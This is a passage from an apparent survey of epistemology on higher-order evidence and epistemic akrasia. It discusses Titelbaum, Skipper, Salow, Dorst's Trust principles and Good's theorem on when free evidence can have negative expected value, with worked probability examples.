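The four-position dial resembles the dartboard. When the hand is at 4, "the hand is at an odd position" and "my evidence supports 'odd' to degree 1/3" are true at exactly the same positions among those the observer cannot rule out. A coherent observer who is 2/3 confident of the first must therefore be 2/3 confident of the second. The observer also has no reason to adopt whatever confidence the evidence supports. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between one's confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so that lower scores are better. The observer expects their own confidence of 2/3 to score 2/9, while whatever confidence the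 evidence supports would score 4/9 at every position.

The evidence on this dial always favours the wrong answer about "odd", so even-money bets in line with it always lose. If observers understand the set-up, notice that they are 2/3 confident of "odd", and are certain that their confidence matches their evidence, they can infer that the hand is at an even position. They can remain akratic only if they cannot tell how confident they are, or doubt that their confidence is rational.

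Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, calls the second condition modesty and argues that it is common. He is confident of his paper's thesis that epistemic akrasia can be rational, but he remembers being overconfident about the theses of earlier papers, so he leaves open that he should be less confident of this one. Neither condition is very plausible for the small dial, since most people can tell whether they are inclined to bet on "odd" or against it. Both are more plausible for the dial with sixty positions and a margin of 5, where the observer would have to distinguish a confidence of 6/11 from one of 5/11.

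Horowitz's diagnosis does not cover the red wall case, because the evidence there is a good guide to whether the wall is red. It supports the claim that the wall is red completely when the wall is red, and only to degree 0.9 when it is not. Someone in the bad case who follows their evidence would say "it's 90 per cent likely that the wall is red, but I estimate that my evidence supports this to degree 0.99", which sounds like an admission of underconfidence. They would refuse to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the wall is red, although they estimate that the ticket is worth 99 cents on their evidence.

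Other kinds of akrasia may also be harmless. In *The rationality of epistemic akrasia*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) present several families of counterexamples to the enkratic requirement, in reply to those who hope to treat the counterexamples as a few isolated exceptions. Some arise from people's imperfect access to their own beliefs. If belief is not luminous, someone might reasonably think it would be irrational to believe a claim without realising that they already believe it. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), goes further, arguing that akrasia is never irrational in itself. On his view, something else is wrong in the typical cases, and even moderate enkratic principles fail. His *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) discusses people who lose confidence in a theory of rationality but continue to believe as it prescribes.

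### Ruling out rational mistakes about rationality

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), defends a strict enkratic requirement, on which rationality forbids having an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. From this he derives the Fixed Point Thesis that "[m]istakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that rationality requires Sam to believe that Lucy is the thief. If he could also rationally believe that rationality forbids that belief, he could be akratic without violating any rational requirement, which the enkratic requirement rules out. So the second belief cannot be rational, whatever Alex tells him. Titelbaum accepts the consequence that a person's total evidence about what rationality requires can never be misleading.

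This needs explaining, because people can have misleading evidence on most subjects. According to Whiting, Titelbaum and Smithies reply that everyone always has sufficient a priori grounds, available by reflection alone, for true beliefs about what rationality requires, and that these grounds defeat Alex's testimony. Whiting doubts that the grounds are always available to fallible people, or always strong enough. The reply is easier to accept as a claim about ideal reasoners, like those in Williamson's models, who are certain of every logical truth.

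A person who satisfied Titelbaum's requirement would pass the tests that Sam failed. He would say that Lucy is the thief and that his evidence shows it, and he would arrest her without asking anyone to stop him. But he would also have to dismiss Alex's warning and conclude that fatigue had not affected him that night, which seems dogmatic to many people. The principle about akrasia does not require him to do this, because it forbids only the combination. Sam could satisfy it by accepting the warning and giving up his belief about Lucy, as Richard Feldman and others recommend.

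The Fixed Point Thesis has little bearing on the dial and the wall, because the observer of the dial makes no mistake about what rationality requires. They can know exactly how strongly each possible body of evidence would support each claim and still not know which body of evidence they have. Salow likewise treats the denial that evidence about evidential support can be misleading as independent of the dispute over access. Anyone who extends the enkratic requirement to the dial must also hold that people can always identify their evidence, as Smithies does.

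### Certainty about one's total evidence

In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper accepts the enkratic requirement for degrees of confidence and agrees that it requires people to be certain what their total evidence supports. He must then answer the charge of dogmatism. In his example, Miss Modest rationally believes that she is more intelligent than average, then reads that most people overrate themselves. If she was already certain that her confidence was rational, it seems that she should dismiss the finding as misleading about her.

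Skipper's solution is to separate a person's total evidence from their first-order evidence, the part that bears directly on the question. Miss Modest can be certain what her total evidence supports while being unsure what her first-order evidence supports. Her confidence should equal her estimate of what her first-order evidence supports. Suppose she at first thinks it equally likely that her first-order evidence supports 80 or 90 per cent confidence, so her own confidence is 85 per cent. After reading about the bias, she thinks 20 and 30 per cent equally likely, and her confidence falls to 25 per cent. She is not akratic at either time, because she is certain that her total evidence supports the confidence she has.

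The proposal has attractive results for Sam, who becomes less confident that Lucy is guilty, bets more cautiously, and cannot use his own verdicts to build up a record of success. But Skipper acknowledges that it has costs. Miss Modest may doubt how well she has judged the finding about bias, then doubt how well she has judged that doubt, and so on without end. Skipper conjectures that repeated correction converges on a single degree of confidence that leaves no doubt about what her total evidence supports, but he knows of no independent way to defend this.

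His view also conflicts with conditionalization, the rule that one's new confidence in a claim should be one's old confidence in it conditional on what one has learned. If Miss Modest's first-order evidence was once all the evidence she had, then on Skipper's view she was certain then what it supported. Conditionalization never removes certainty, so she should still be certain of it after reading about the bias, and the finding should not change her mind. One could avoid the conflict by denying that anyone ever has only first-order evidence, or by giving up conditionalization.

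Skipper sets anti-luminosity aside because, he says, people who accept it have already rejected higher-order certainty. This is a fair way to limit his topic, but it means his solution addresses doubts about one's reasoning and not doubts about what one's evidence is. The observer of the dial can account for every doubt about their own reasoning and still be unable to tell whether the hand is at 3, 4 or 1.

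### Elusive externalism

In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow tries to keep the enkratic requirement while accepting that negative access fails. He argues that a person's evidence can support an akratic state that the person could not rationally be in, even if being rational is just following one's evidence. For example, someone who has strong evidence that it will rain but doesn't yet believe it has evidence for "it will rain and I don't believe that it will". Once they follow that evidence and believe that it will rain, their evidence no longer supports the conjunction. Salow argues that the evidence in cases like the red wall is unstable too, so that people have evidence that supports an akratic state only while they are failing to follow it.

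He explains the instability through contextualism, the view that what a word such as "know" or "evidence" picks out depends on the speaker's standards. In a loose sense, someone can have "the wall is red" as part of their evidence just by looking, provided that the light is in fact normal. In a strict sense, they must have checked the light first. Salow says that a person takes a possibility seriously if their full beliefs leave it open. He proposes that anyone who takes trick lighting seriously uses "my evidence" in the strict sense. There are then two kinds of case:

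- The person takes trick lighting seriously and is 0.9 confident that the wall is red. She knows that she hasn't checked the light, so she knows that the wall's colour is not part of her strict evidence, whatever colour it is. She estimates that her evidence supports "red" to degree 0.9, which matches her confidence.
- The person fully believes that the wall is red and doesn't take trick lighting seriously. She uses "my evidence" in the loose sense and believes that it includes the wall's being red. She estimates the support at 1, which again matches her confidence.

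If the wall is really white, the second person is a counterexample to negative access, and her loose evidence supports the akratic combination of 0.9 and 0.99. But she does not hold that combination, because she believes more than her evidence warrants. To correct this she would have to take trick lighting seriously, and then "my evidence" would switch to the strict sense. She could still say that she estimates the support at 0.99 by the standard she has just given up. Salow thinks this is no more akratic than breaking a rule one rejects.

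His general theory assumes that evidence is knowledge. Each context has a set S of salient possibilities, which includes every possibility the speaker takes seriously. Someone's belief in p counts as knowledge, relative to S, only if they do not falsely believe p in any possibility close to their actual situation or to a member of S. Suppose a woman takes seriously a world w where she believes p without knowing it. Then there is a possibility v, close either to w or to some member of S, in which she falsely believes p. Since she takes w seriously, w is in S, so v is close to a member of S in either case. So, by her current standards, she would not know p in any world, and she can work this out. Therefore w is not a world where she lacks knowledge without being able to tell.

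According to a result Salow calls the Blindspot Thesis, a fully coherent person is always certain that she is not currently a counterexample to negative access. Some people are counterexamples, but they cannot coherently suspect that they are. Salow uses this certainty to prove that a coherent person's degrees of confidence are never akratic if she satisfies positive access, knows that she does, and knows how strongly each body of evidence supports each claim.

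Salow denies that this concedes the point to internalists. Reflection seems to tell people what their evidence is, but he argues that it only replaces that question with an easier one, about evidence in the strict sense. He compares reflection to an app that promises to put you in a position to know your bank balance and then, at the press of a button, gives all your money to charity.

As first stated, the theory applies too widely. Suppose you have stolen a friend's lunch from the fridge. You know that he doesn't know it is gone, and that he can't tell that he doesn't know where it is. But the theory implies that, because you take the theft seriously, your standards for "know" rise so high that he obviously fails to meet them and can tell that he fails. Salow therefore lets standards rise only in response to possibilities that threaten the speaker's own reliability. This gives the right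 result about the lunch, but it means that people hold their own beliefs to a standard they don't apply to other people's.

The main drawback of this solution is that a coherent person must make an exception of herself. She may know that almost everyone else violates negative access and that she has often done so herself, but she must be certain that she is not doing so now. Salow compares this with the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but also believes, from experience, that the book contains mistakes. Others who accept the notion of full belief therefore face a similar difficulty, but that does not resolve this one. The solution also depends on contextualism or a close relative of it, such as relativism about "evidence". Salow doubts that a view on which "evidence" has a single fixed meaning could do as well.

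Salow also sees no obvious way to extend the strategy to failures of positive access. In the case of the unmarked clock, a stricter standard only widens the observer's margin for error, so an observer who learns anything by looking still cannot tell exactly what their evidence is. Salow thinks externalists can reject the arguments against positive access, which would leave them only the red-wall cases to deal with. Those who accept Williamson's argument about the clock cannot respond this way, and Williamson himself accepts that an observer who follows such evidence can be rationally akratic.

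## How to defer to evidence one cannot fully identify

Level-splitters allow a person's confidence in a claim to differ widely from their opinion about how strongly the evidence supports it. Strict enkratic requirements forbid this, but only by also forbidding uncertainty about what one's evidence supports. In *Evidence*, Dorst looks for a rule between these positions. He starts from two claims he considers truisms. One is that it is sometimes rational to be modest, that is, uncertain what one's evidence supports. The other is that people should always treat their evidence as a guide, so that their opinions about what it supports constrain their other opinions.

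Modesty is hard to combine with treating the evidence as a guide. A modest person leaves open several possibilities for what the rational opinion is. To treat the evidence as a guide, they must expect the rational opinion to correlate with the truth, whichever of these possibilities is actual. Dorst takes no view on what evidence consists of, so his argument does not depend on identifying evidence with knowledge.

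### Disagreement with a peer

Dorst argues that anyone who takes disagreement seriously needs both truisms. Suppose you and your colleague Disa look at two spoons, and you know you share all the evidence about which is longer. The evidence supports 0.7 confidence that the top one is longer, and you are 0.7 confident. Dorst thinks that if you then learn Disa is less confident, you should become less confident too.

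If you were certain that the evidence supports exactly 0.7, Disa's opinion would give you no reason to change your own. She can learn about the spoons only through the evidence you share. If you already know what that evidence supports, you can learn from her opinion how well she has judged it, but nothing more about the spoons. So her opinion matters only if you are modest, meaning uncertain about what the evidence supports.

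But modesty is not enough. Suppose your evidence could support 0.7 confidence in the conjunction "the top spoon is longer, and my evidence supports this to a degree below 0.7". If Disa then convinced you that the support is below 0.7, you could still be at least 0.7 confident that the top spoon is longer, because you already expected it to be longer in such cases. Dorst calls this Misguided Evidence. Ruling it out requires your opinions about the evidence to constrain your opinions about the spoons.

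Not everyone will accept this argument. Titelbaum denies that people can have misleading total evidence about what rationality requires, so he can say that you should ignore Disa because you judged the evidence correctly. A level-splitter can also deny that her opinion must change yours. But most philosophers who write about disagreement think that you should give her opinion some weight in a case like this, and they need a rule that allows modesty and still provides guidance.

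### Reflection

The obvious rule is Reflection, which tells you to adopt whatever opinion you learn your evidence supports. With P again standing for the rational degrees of confidence,

P(q | P(q) = c) = c.

Dorst shows with a small example that this rules out modesty. Suppose that either you or Imani is the expert, the one whose opinions are exactly those your shared evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert. You think it equally likely that she is and that you are. Let q be the claim that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires you to be 0.5 confident of q, conditional on the expert's being 0.5 confident of it. But Imani is certain of q, so if the expert is only 0.5 confident of it, the expert is you and q is false, and your conditional confidence in q should be 0.

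The same problem arises whenever the rational opinions might be modest, meaning that they include some doubt about which opinions are rational. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose you leave open that a certain modest set of opinions is the rational one. Reflection requires you to adopt that set unchanged, conditional on its being the rational one. But on that condition you must be certain that it is the rational one, while the set itself includes doubt about this. You can therefore obey Reflection only if you are certain that the rational opinions are not modest.

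Reflection fails because learning what your evidence supports can give you new evidence. When the expert in the example formed a confidence of 0.5, the expert did not know who the expert was. Once you suppose that the expert's confidence is 0.5, you do know who the expert is, and you should take that into account.

### New Reflection and the sycophants

Adam Elga's New Reflection makes this correction. Conditional on a certain set of opinions being the rational one, you should adopt those opinions as they would be after learning that fact. If ρ is the set of opinions,

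P(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

This gives the right answer in the Imani case. If the rational opinions are yours, you update them on the fact that you are the expert, so your confidence that Imani is the expert falls to 0.

Dorst accepts that people should obey New Reflection but argues that it is far too weak. In his example, Sybil and Phan have the same evidence, and they know that whichever of them is more diligent has the opinions it supports. Sybil is 0.9 confident that Phan is more diligent, and Phan is 0.9 confident that Sybil is. So the evidence supports the claim that Phan is more diligent to degree 0.1 if the claim is true, and to degree 0.9 if it is false. Sybil and Phan satisfy New Reflection, because once they learn whose opinions are rational, they know who is more diligent and agree about everything. Yet before learning this, they can be certain that their evidence supports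 the wrong answer about who is more diligent.

Suppose they can bet a dollar at even odds on whether Phan is the diligent one, or decline to bet. They know that betting in line with the evidence will lose them a dollar and that declining will lose them nothing. They also know that a confidence of 1/2 would be closer to the truth than the rational confidence. Dorst concludes that a theory that allows such cases cannot explain why anyone should follow their evidence.

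One might reply that rationality can obviously be bad for people, for example if someone threatens to empty the bank account of anyone who is rational. Dorst answers that this threat penalizes people for being rational. Sybil and Phan's options have the same payoffs whether they are rational or not, but following the evidence makes them choose the worst one.

Sybil and Phan's evidence is already transparent, since both access principles hold in their case, so transparency does not remove their uncertainty. Neither can rule out either possibility, so they have the same evidence in both. They are uncertain what that evidence supports, and models with a single known prior exclude this kind of uncertainty. But New Reflection also permits the four-position dial, where the observer knows the prior but is uncertain what the evidence is. Learning which opinions are rational would reveal where the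 hand is, so New Reflection holds trivially, even though the evidence about whether the hand is at an odd position always favours the wrong answer.

### Trust

Dorst's own rule weakens Reflection in a different way. In its simple form, it says that if you learn that your evidence supports a claim to at least degree t, you should be at least t confident of it:

P(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The Imani case shows why "at least t" works where "exactly t" fails. The evidence there supports q either to degree 0.5 or to degree 1. Learning that the support is exactly 0.5 rules out the higher value, which counts against q if q is more likely to be true when its support is stronger. Learning that the support is at least t can rule out only lower values, so it never counts against q. Someone with the rational opinions was already at least t confident of q, and learning this gives them no reason to become less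 confident. Since you have learned the same thing, you should also be at least t confident of q.

Hedden and Dorst (2021) give an example in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*. You see wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office but aren't sure how strongly they support the claim that he carves wood there, since they might have come in on his boots. If you learned that the support was strong, perhaps because shavings rarely stick to boots, you would become more confident that he carves there.

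The rule also works in the other direction. If you learn that your evidence supports a claim to at most degree t, you should be at most t confident of it. The two halves together do not imply Reflection. Both halves hold in the Imani case, where learning that the support for q is at least 0.5 gives you no new information, and you stay at 0.5. But if you then learn that the support is also at most 0.8, your confidence drops to 0, which is outside the range from 0.5 to 0.8.

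Your evidence should remain a guide when you learn something else as well, so the full rule, Trust, covers conditional opinions. For any proposition r that you might learn,

P(q | r and P(q | r) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst proves that Trust holds throughout a model if and only if two other principles do, which he compares to a map and a compass. Under the map principle, you should react to new information as you know the expert would. Under the compass principle, learning that the support for a claim is at least t should never make you less confident of it. Sybil and Phan satisfy the map principle but not the compass principle. If they learn that the evidence supports, to at least degree 0.9, that Phan is the diligent one, they can infer that he isn't.

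Trust also implies Dorst's verdict about Disa. Suppose the rational confidence that the top spoon is longer is either high or low. It is in fact high, and Disa's opinion is some indication of which it is. Her lower confidence then makes it more likely that the rational confidence is low. Given Trust, this must make you less confident that the top spoon is longer.

### How far opinions may diverge

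Trust limits how far your confidence in a claim can fall below what you think the evidence supports. If you should be at least s confident that the evidence supports q to at least degree t, you should be at least s·t confident of q. This is because the probability of q is at least the probability that q is true and has support of at least t. This joint probability equals the probability of such support, which is at least s, multiplied by the probability of q given such support, which is at least t by Trust.

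So if you should be 0.9 confident that you should be at least 0.9 confident of a claim, you should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 confident of it. This bound also limits how much you can doubt the confidence you already have. If you should be 0.1 confident of a claim, you can be at most 1/2 confident that you should be at least 0.2 confident of it, and at most 1/9 confident that you should be at least 0.9 confident of it. If you should be 0.5 confident of the claim, that last limit rises to 5/9.

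Dorst shows that Trust implies no stronger bound of this kind, and the red wall case meets the bound exactly. In the bad case, where the wall is white, the probability that the evidence supports "the wall is red" to degree 1 is 0.9. The probability of "the wall is red" must therefore be at least 0.9 × 1, and it is exactly 0.9. So Trust permits the mild akrasia in this case.

The dial violates this bound when the hand is at 1. There is then a 2/3 probability that "odd" has a probability of 2/3, so under Trust "odd" should have a probability of at least 4/9, but its probability is 1/3. The violation is much larger for Salow's creature, which has 10,000 ways of learning facts. When all of them have failed, the claim that they all work should be at least 98 per cent probable under Trust, but it is about 1 per cent probable.

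### What Trust costs

Trust entails positive access, the principle that if you should be certain of q, you should be certain that you should be. Suppose you should be certain of q but should leave open that you shouldn't be. If you learned that your evidence does not support certainty in q, Trust would require you to become less than certain of it. But conditioning on further information never removes certainty, so you would remain certain. Trust therefore rules out such cases, including Williamson's clock, whose observer is certain that the hand is in some interval but leaves open that their evidence does not make this certain.

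Trust does allow negative access to fail, as it does in the cases of the red wall and the painted mule. In models with a single known prior, all the modesty that Trust allows comes from these failures, because if both access principles held, there would be no uncertainty about what the evidence supports.

Salow's creature satisfies positive access, so Trust must require something more. Dorst proves that, in single-prior models, Trust requires the bodies of evidence one might have to be nested. This means that for any two of them, either the worlds left open by one include all the worlds left open by the other, or no world is left open by both.

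An example with two paintings shows why this is controversial. Suppose that each is equally likely to be real or fake, independently of the other, and that you can recognize a real painting as real but can't recognize a fake as fake. If both are fake, you can rule out nothing. If exactly one is real, you know that it is real but leave open whether the other is. Your evidence when only the first is real therefore overlaps with your evidence when only the second is real, because each leaves open that both paintings are real, but neither body of evidence contains the other.

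Trust then fails for the claim that both paintings are real. Its support is 1 if both are real, 1/2 if exactly one is, and 1/4 if neither is. Suppose that both are fake. Conditional on the support being at least 1/2, three equally likely possibilities remain, and the claim is true in only one of them. Your conditional confidence in it should therefore be 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 that Trust requires.

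Dorst replies that the description leaves something out. If only the first painting is real, you are certain that if just one of them is real, it is the first. He argues that this conditional must also be true in any situation you leave open. So if you leave open that both are real, your knowledge that the first is real must be more robust in that situation than your knowledge that the second is. The same reasoning, starting from the case where only the second is real, implies that your knowledge about the first must also be less robust, which is impossible. He concludes that we should divide the case where both are real into several cases, according to which painting you recognise more robustly.

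This makes the bodies of evidence nested, but it requires that, when only the first painting is real, you can rule out the possibility that both are real and you recognise both equally well. If you can't tell whether the second painting is real, it is hard to see how you could.

### Williamson's reasons for caution

Dorst thinks that Trust forces a choice on philosophers who put knowledge at the centre of epistemology and reject KK. If people should be certain of exactly what they are in a position to know, positive access implies KK. He would keep KK, because the case against it relies mainly on margin-for-error arguments, which one can resist in several ways.

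Williamson warns against using truisms to settle the structure of evidence, though he is not replying to Dorst. People talk of weighing evidence, which suggests that two pieces of evidence for a claim must support it more strongly together than either does alone. But suppose someone picks a number at random from 1 to 100. The information that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50 makes it 25/26 probable that the number is odd. So does the information that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50. Together they entail that the number is 50, which is even. Williamson concludes that common sense is a poor source of rules about the structure of evidence, and that the way to defeat a theory of evidence is to produce a better one.

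"At least 0.5" and "at most 0.8" can each be safe to follow without being safe to follow together. The example explains well how overlooking this makes Reflection seem obvious. Dorst avoids this mistake, and he does not rely only on how natural Trust sounds. Sybil, Phan and the observer of the dial would all lose money by following their evidence.

Williamson grants that people want guidance from evidence, and that they may not get it if they can't tell what their evidence is. He replies that this counts against a theory only if another theory does better, and he doubts that any will. That is a good answer to the complaint that the observer can't tell what to believe about the dial, but a weaker answer to Dorst's complaint that the observer can tell, before looking, that following the evidence and betting on "odd" is sure to lose.

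But if what people see is part of their evidence, and seeing requires a margin for error, then positive access fails, whether or not its failure makes evidence a worse guide. Trust gives its defenders a reason to want an explanation of why positive access holds, but it does not provide one. They therefore need an account of evidence that does, such as Stalnaker's information account or Das and Salow's view of self-knowledge.

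### From Trust to Total Trust

Dorst conjectured that Trust is necessary and sufficient for preferring the expert's decisions to one's own (discussed in the next section). Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer. It has three possible cases, and a different candidate is the expert in each. The table shows how probable each candidate thinks the three cases are, and the resulting estimate of a bet that pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third.

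| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Estimated value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Second candidate | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third candidate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| You | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |

Your opinions satisfy Trust for every claim, and you are certain that the expert, whoever it is, expects the bet to make money. Yet you expect it to lose money. Trust allows this because it covers only the probabilities of claims, not estimates of quantities such as the value of a bet.

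The replacement, Total Trust, also covers estimates of quantities. For any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. This includes Trust as a special case, because the probability of a claim is the estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, provided that a wide range of measures count as reasonable.

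Dorst and colleagues also work out what the candidates must be like for anyone to totally trust the expert. Each candidate's opinions must be a weighted average of what that candidate would think on learning that they are the expert and the opinions of the other candidates they leave open. The person who defers must have an average of the candidates' opinions. In the bad case of the red wall, someone who learned that their opinions were the rational ones would be certain that the wall is white, while the only other candidate is certain that it is red. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the right confidence that the wall is red, 0.9. No weights work for Sybil. If she learned that she was the expert, she would be certain that she is the diligent one, and Phan is 0.9 confident that Sybil is. An average of 1 and 0.9 cannot be as low as 0.1, her actual confidence.

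The correction does not affect people who know what any given body of evidence supports but not which one they have. For them, Trust and Total Trust are equivalent. The correction matters when people are unsure what a given body of evidence supports, or when they defer to someone with a different prior.

Total Trust is no less demanding than Trust, since it also entails positive access. Dorst and colleagues leave open what feature of evidence would guarantee positive access. Hedden and Dorst are pessimistic about finding an account of evidence on which both access principles typically hold, but Trust requires only the positive one.

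Both rules require people to defer to their evidence on every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that most deference is more limited. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues think that one should defer completely to one's current evidence, but the dial example suggests a more limited policy for those who deny positive access. The claim that the hand is at 1 or 2 has probability 2/3 at both of those positions and 1/3 at the other two, so the evidence favours the truth wherever the hand is, and Simple Trust holds for this claim. The observer can trust the evidence about which half of the dial the hand is in and distrust it about whether the position is odd. But this requires knowing how the dial and their eyesight work, and people rarely know this much about the sources of their evidence.

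## When free evidence has negative expected value

On the four-position dial, the evidence about whether the hand is at an odd position always favours the wrong answer. If money depends on that question, the observer seems better off not looking. This appears to contradict a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, according to which a rational person never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing between options.

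In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow call an observation "free" if it uses up no money, time or opportunities and doesn't affect anything on which the success of the options depends. The theorem is about expectations, so an observation can still mislead on a particular occasion.

### Good's theorem

Suppose a horse has an even chance of winning, and you can either bet $1 on it at even odds or decline. Both options have an expected value of zero. A tipster offers you a free forecast. You think he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that the horse has a 70 per cent chance of winning if he predicts a win and a 30 per cent chance if he predicts a loss. If you listen, you will bet only when he predicts a win, so you expect to gain 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20. If you thought his forecasts were worthless, you would ignore them and lose nothing by listening.

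For the general proof, let u(a, w) be the value of option a in world w, and let E₁, …, Eₘ be the propositions one might learn by looking. Good assumes that exactly one of them is true in each world, and that one learns whichever it is. The propositions therefore divide the worlds into separate cells. Let an option's contribution in a cell be the sum of Prior(w) × u(a, w) over the worlds in that cell. The option's expected value is then the sum of its contributions in all the cells.

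1. Someone who doesn't look must take the same option in every cell. Let a* be the best option for this purpose.
2. Someone who looks and learns Eᵢ takes the option with the highest expected value given Eᵢ. Its contribution in that cell is at least as large as that of a*, because a* was also available.
3. Since this is true of every cell, the total is at least as large for the person who looks.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

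The proof assumes that people maximise expected utility, update by conditionalization, and know in advance that they will do both. Less obviously, it assumes that they will know what they have learned. This assumption comes from the use of separate cells. If people learn Eᵢ in all and only the worlds in Eᵢ, those who understand the set-up can tell which proposition they have learned. They also take the option chosen as best across Eᵢ in all of those worlds and no others.

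### The losing bet on the dial

Someone offers the observer of the four-position dial a bet that wins or loses $1. The observer may bet on "odd", bet on "even" or decline, and may look at the dial first.

| Real position | Positions left open after looking | Bet that the evidence favours | Expected gain, given the evidence | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 2 | even | $0.33 | −$1 |
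| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | odd | $0.33 | −$1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | even | $0.33 | −$1 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | odd | $0.33 | −$1 |

An observer who looks and follows the evidence loses $1 at every position, while one who neither looks nor bets loses nothing. The observer can work this out before looking, so the expected value of looking is −$1.

Good's proof fails here because the possible bodies of evidence overlap. "Even" is the better bet given that the hand is at 4, 1 or 2, because it wins at 4 and 2. But the observer has this evidence, and so makes the bet, only when the hand is at 1, where "Even" loses.

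Ahmed and Salow use a dial with sixty positions, and an observer who looks can tell where the hand is to within one step. Bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Someone who doesn't look buys neither bet, while someone who looks always pays 60 cents for the losing bet.

The observer knows in advance that if their evidence is "4, 1 or 2", the hand is at 1 and a bet on "even" will lose. This doesn't help them avoid the loss, because to apply it after looking, they would have to know that this is their evidence, and having the evidence does not put them in a position to know that.

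A better objection, familiar from the discussion of akrasia, is that observers who notice which way they are inclined to bet can infer that the opposite bet will win. Ahmed and Salow answer that one can act rationally on a belief without knowing that one has it. If a dog reaches three paths and can smell that its quarry did not take two of them, it acts rationally in running down the third, though it knows nothing about its own beliefs. This explains how someone could act on evidence they cannot identify, but people notice their own inclinations better than dogs do, so the objection may still apply to them.

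Their variant of the case is a stronger reply. In it, the hand stays visible slightly longer when it is at an odd position. The observer doesn't notice the extra time, but it lets them identify the position exactly. At an odd position they are certain that it is odd, and at an even one they are 2/3 confident that it is odd. They prefer to bet on "odd" in either case, so they learn nothing by noticing their preference. If the bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, then before looking they are equally likely to gain 40 cents or lose 60, which is an expected loss of 10 cents.

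The loss also depends on how confident the observer is of each open position. Someone who gave 80 per cent to the true position and 10 per cent to each neighbour would gain by looking. But if each neighbour gets more than 25 per cent, the evidence favours the wrong answer, and the loss returns at suitable odds. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone whose guesses from a glance are right one time in three and never wrong by more than one step. It seems reasonable for such a person to be equally confident of all three positions, and nobody thought the advice to look before acting excluded people like this.

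### When free evidence never hurts

Separate cells are sufficient for Good's conclusion but not necessary. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) gives weaker conditions that also suffice. Geanakoplos was interested in people who process information mistakenly because they take signals at face value, forget things, or fail to notice when nothing happens, as when a dog does not bark. Epistemologists who accept Williamson's clock example can use the same mathematics, but they deny that the person looking at the clock has made a mistake.

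Geanakoplos proves that free evidence never has negative expected value if three conditions hold: whatever one learns is true, positive access holds, and the bodies of evidence one might have are nested, so that if two of them overlap, one contains the other.

He explains nesting in terms of memory. Suppose someone receives two reports, each of which is good or bad, and remembers only the good ones. If only one report is good, they remember only that one, whether it is the first or the second. Their possible bodies of evidence then overlap without either containing the other. Nesting holds for someone who remembers the reports in a fixed order, so that whenever they remember a report, they also remember every earlier one.

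His proof is by induction. For any set B of worlds where people never leave open a world outside B, he aims to show that following the evidence throughout B has at least as high an expected value as taking any single option throughout B.

In some worlds, the evidence may leave open all of B, and one then takes the option that is best for B as a whole. The remaining worlds fall into sets, which are the largest sets smaller than B that the evidence can leave open. Every remaining world belongs to one of these sets because whatever one learns is true. By nesting, the sets do not overlap. By positive access, the evidence in any world in one of these sets rules out every world outside that set.

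Now suppose that following the evidence does at least as well in each smaller set as any single option, including the option that is best for B. In the other worlds in B, one takes that option anyway, so following the evidence does at least as well as any single option over B as a whole. Since there are finitely many worlds, one can repeat this argument from the smallest sets up to the set of all worlds.

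Conversely, Geanakoplos proves that if any of the conditions fails, there is some prior and some choice for which a person with less information expects to do better.

His example of positive access failing has three equally likely worlds, a, b and c. In a and c one learns nothing, and in b one learns that a is false. A bet wins 3 in c and loses 2 in a or b. In b, where c is still open, the bet has an expected value of 1/2, so one takes it and loses 2. In the other worlds one declines it. The evidence is true and the bodies of evidence are nested, but looking has an expected value of −2/3. Positive access fails in b because one knows that a is false but cannot rule out c, where one would not know this.

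### Why nesting matters

Even when evidence is true and positive access holds, free evidence can have negative expected value. Suppose again that a, b and c are equally likely, and that looking gives the following evidence. A bet on b wins 1 if b is the actual world and loses 0.9 otherwise.

| Actual world | Worlds left open after looking | Probability of b | Expected value of the bet, given the evidence | Actual result |
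|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | 1/2 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| b | b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | b, c | 1/2 | 0.05 | −0.9 |

Someone who looks will take the bet in every world. Before looking, they can calculate that this has an expected value of (−0.9 + 1 − 0.9)/3, or about −0.27. Someone who doesn't look expects the same from the bet, so they decline it and get 0. Geanakoplos's version makes b slightly more likely than a or c and offers even odds, for an expected loss of 1/7.

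Nesting fails because "a or b" and "b or c" share b, but neither contains the other. The chance of winning in b justifies the bet in both a and c. But b is only one world, and its gain cannot offset the combined losses in a and c.

The two paintings from the discussion of Trust are a realistic case with this structure. Suppose you know that at least one is real. In a, only the first is real; in b, both are; and in c, only the second is. You recognise real paintings but not fakes, so you will always be inclined to bet that both are real.

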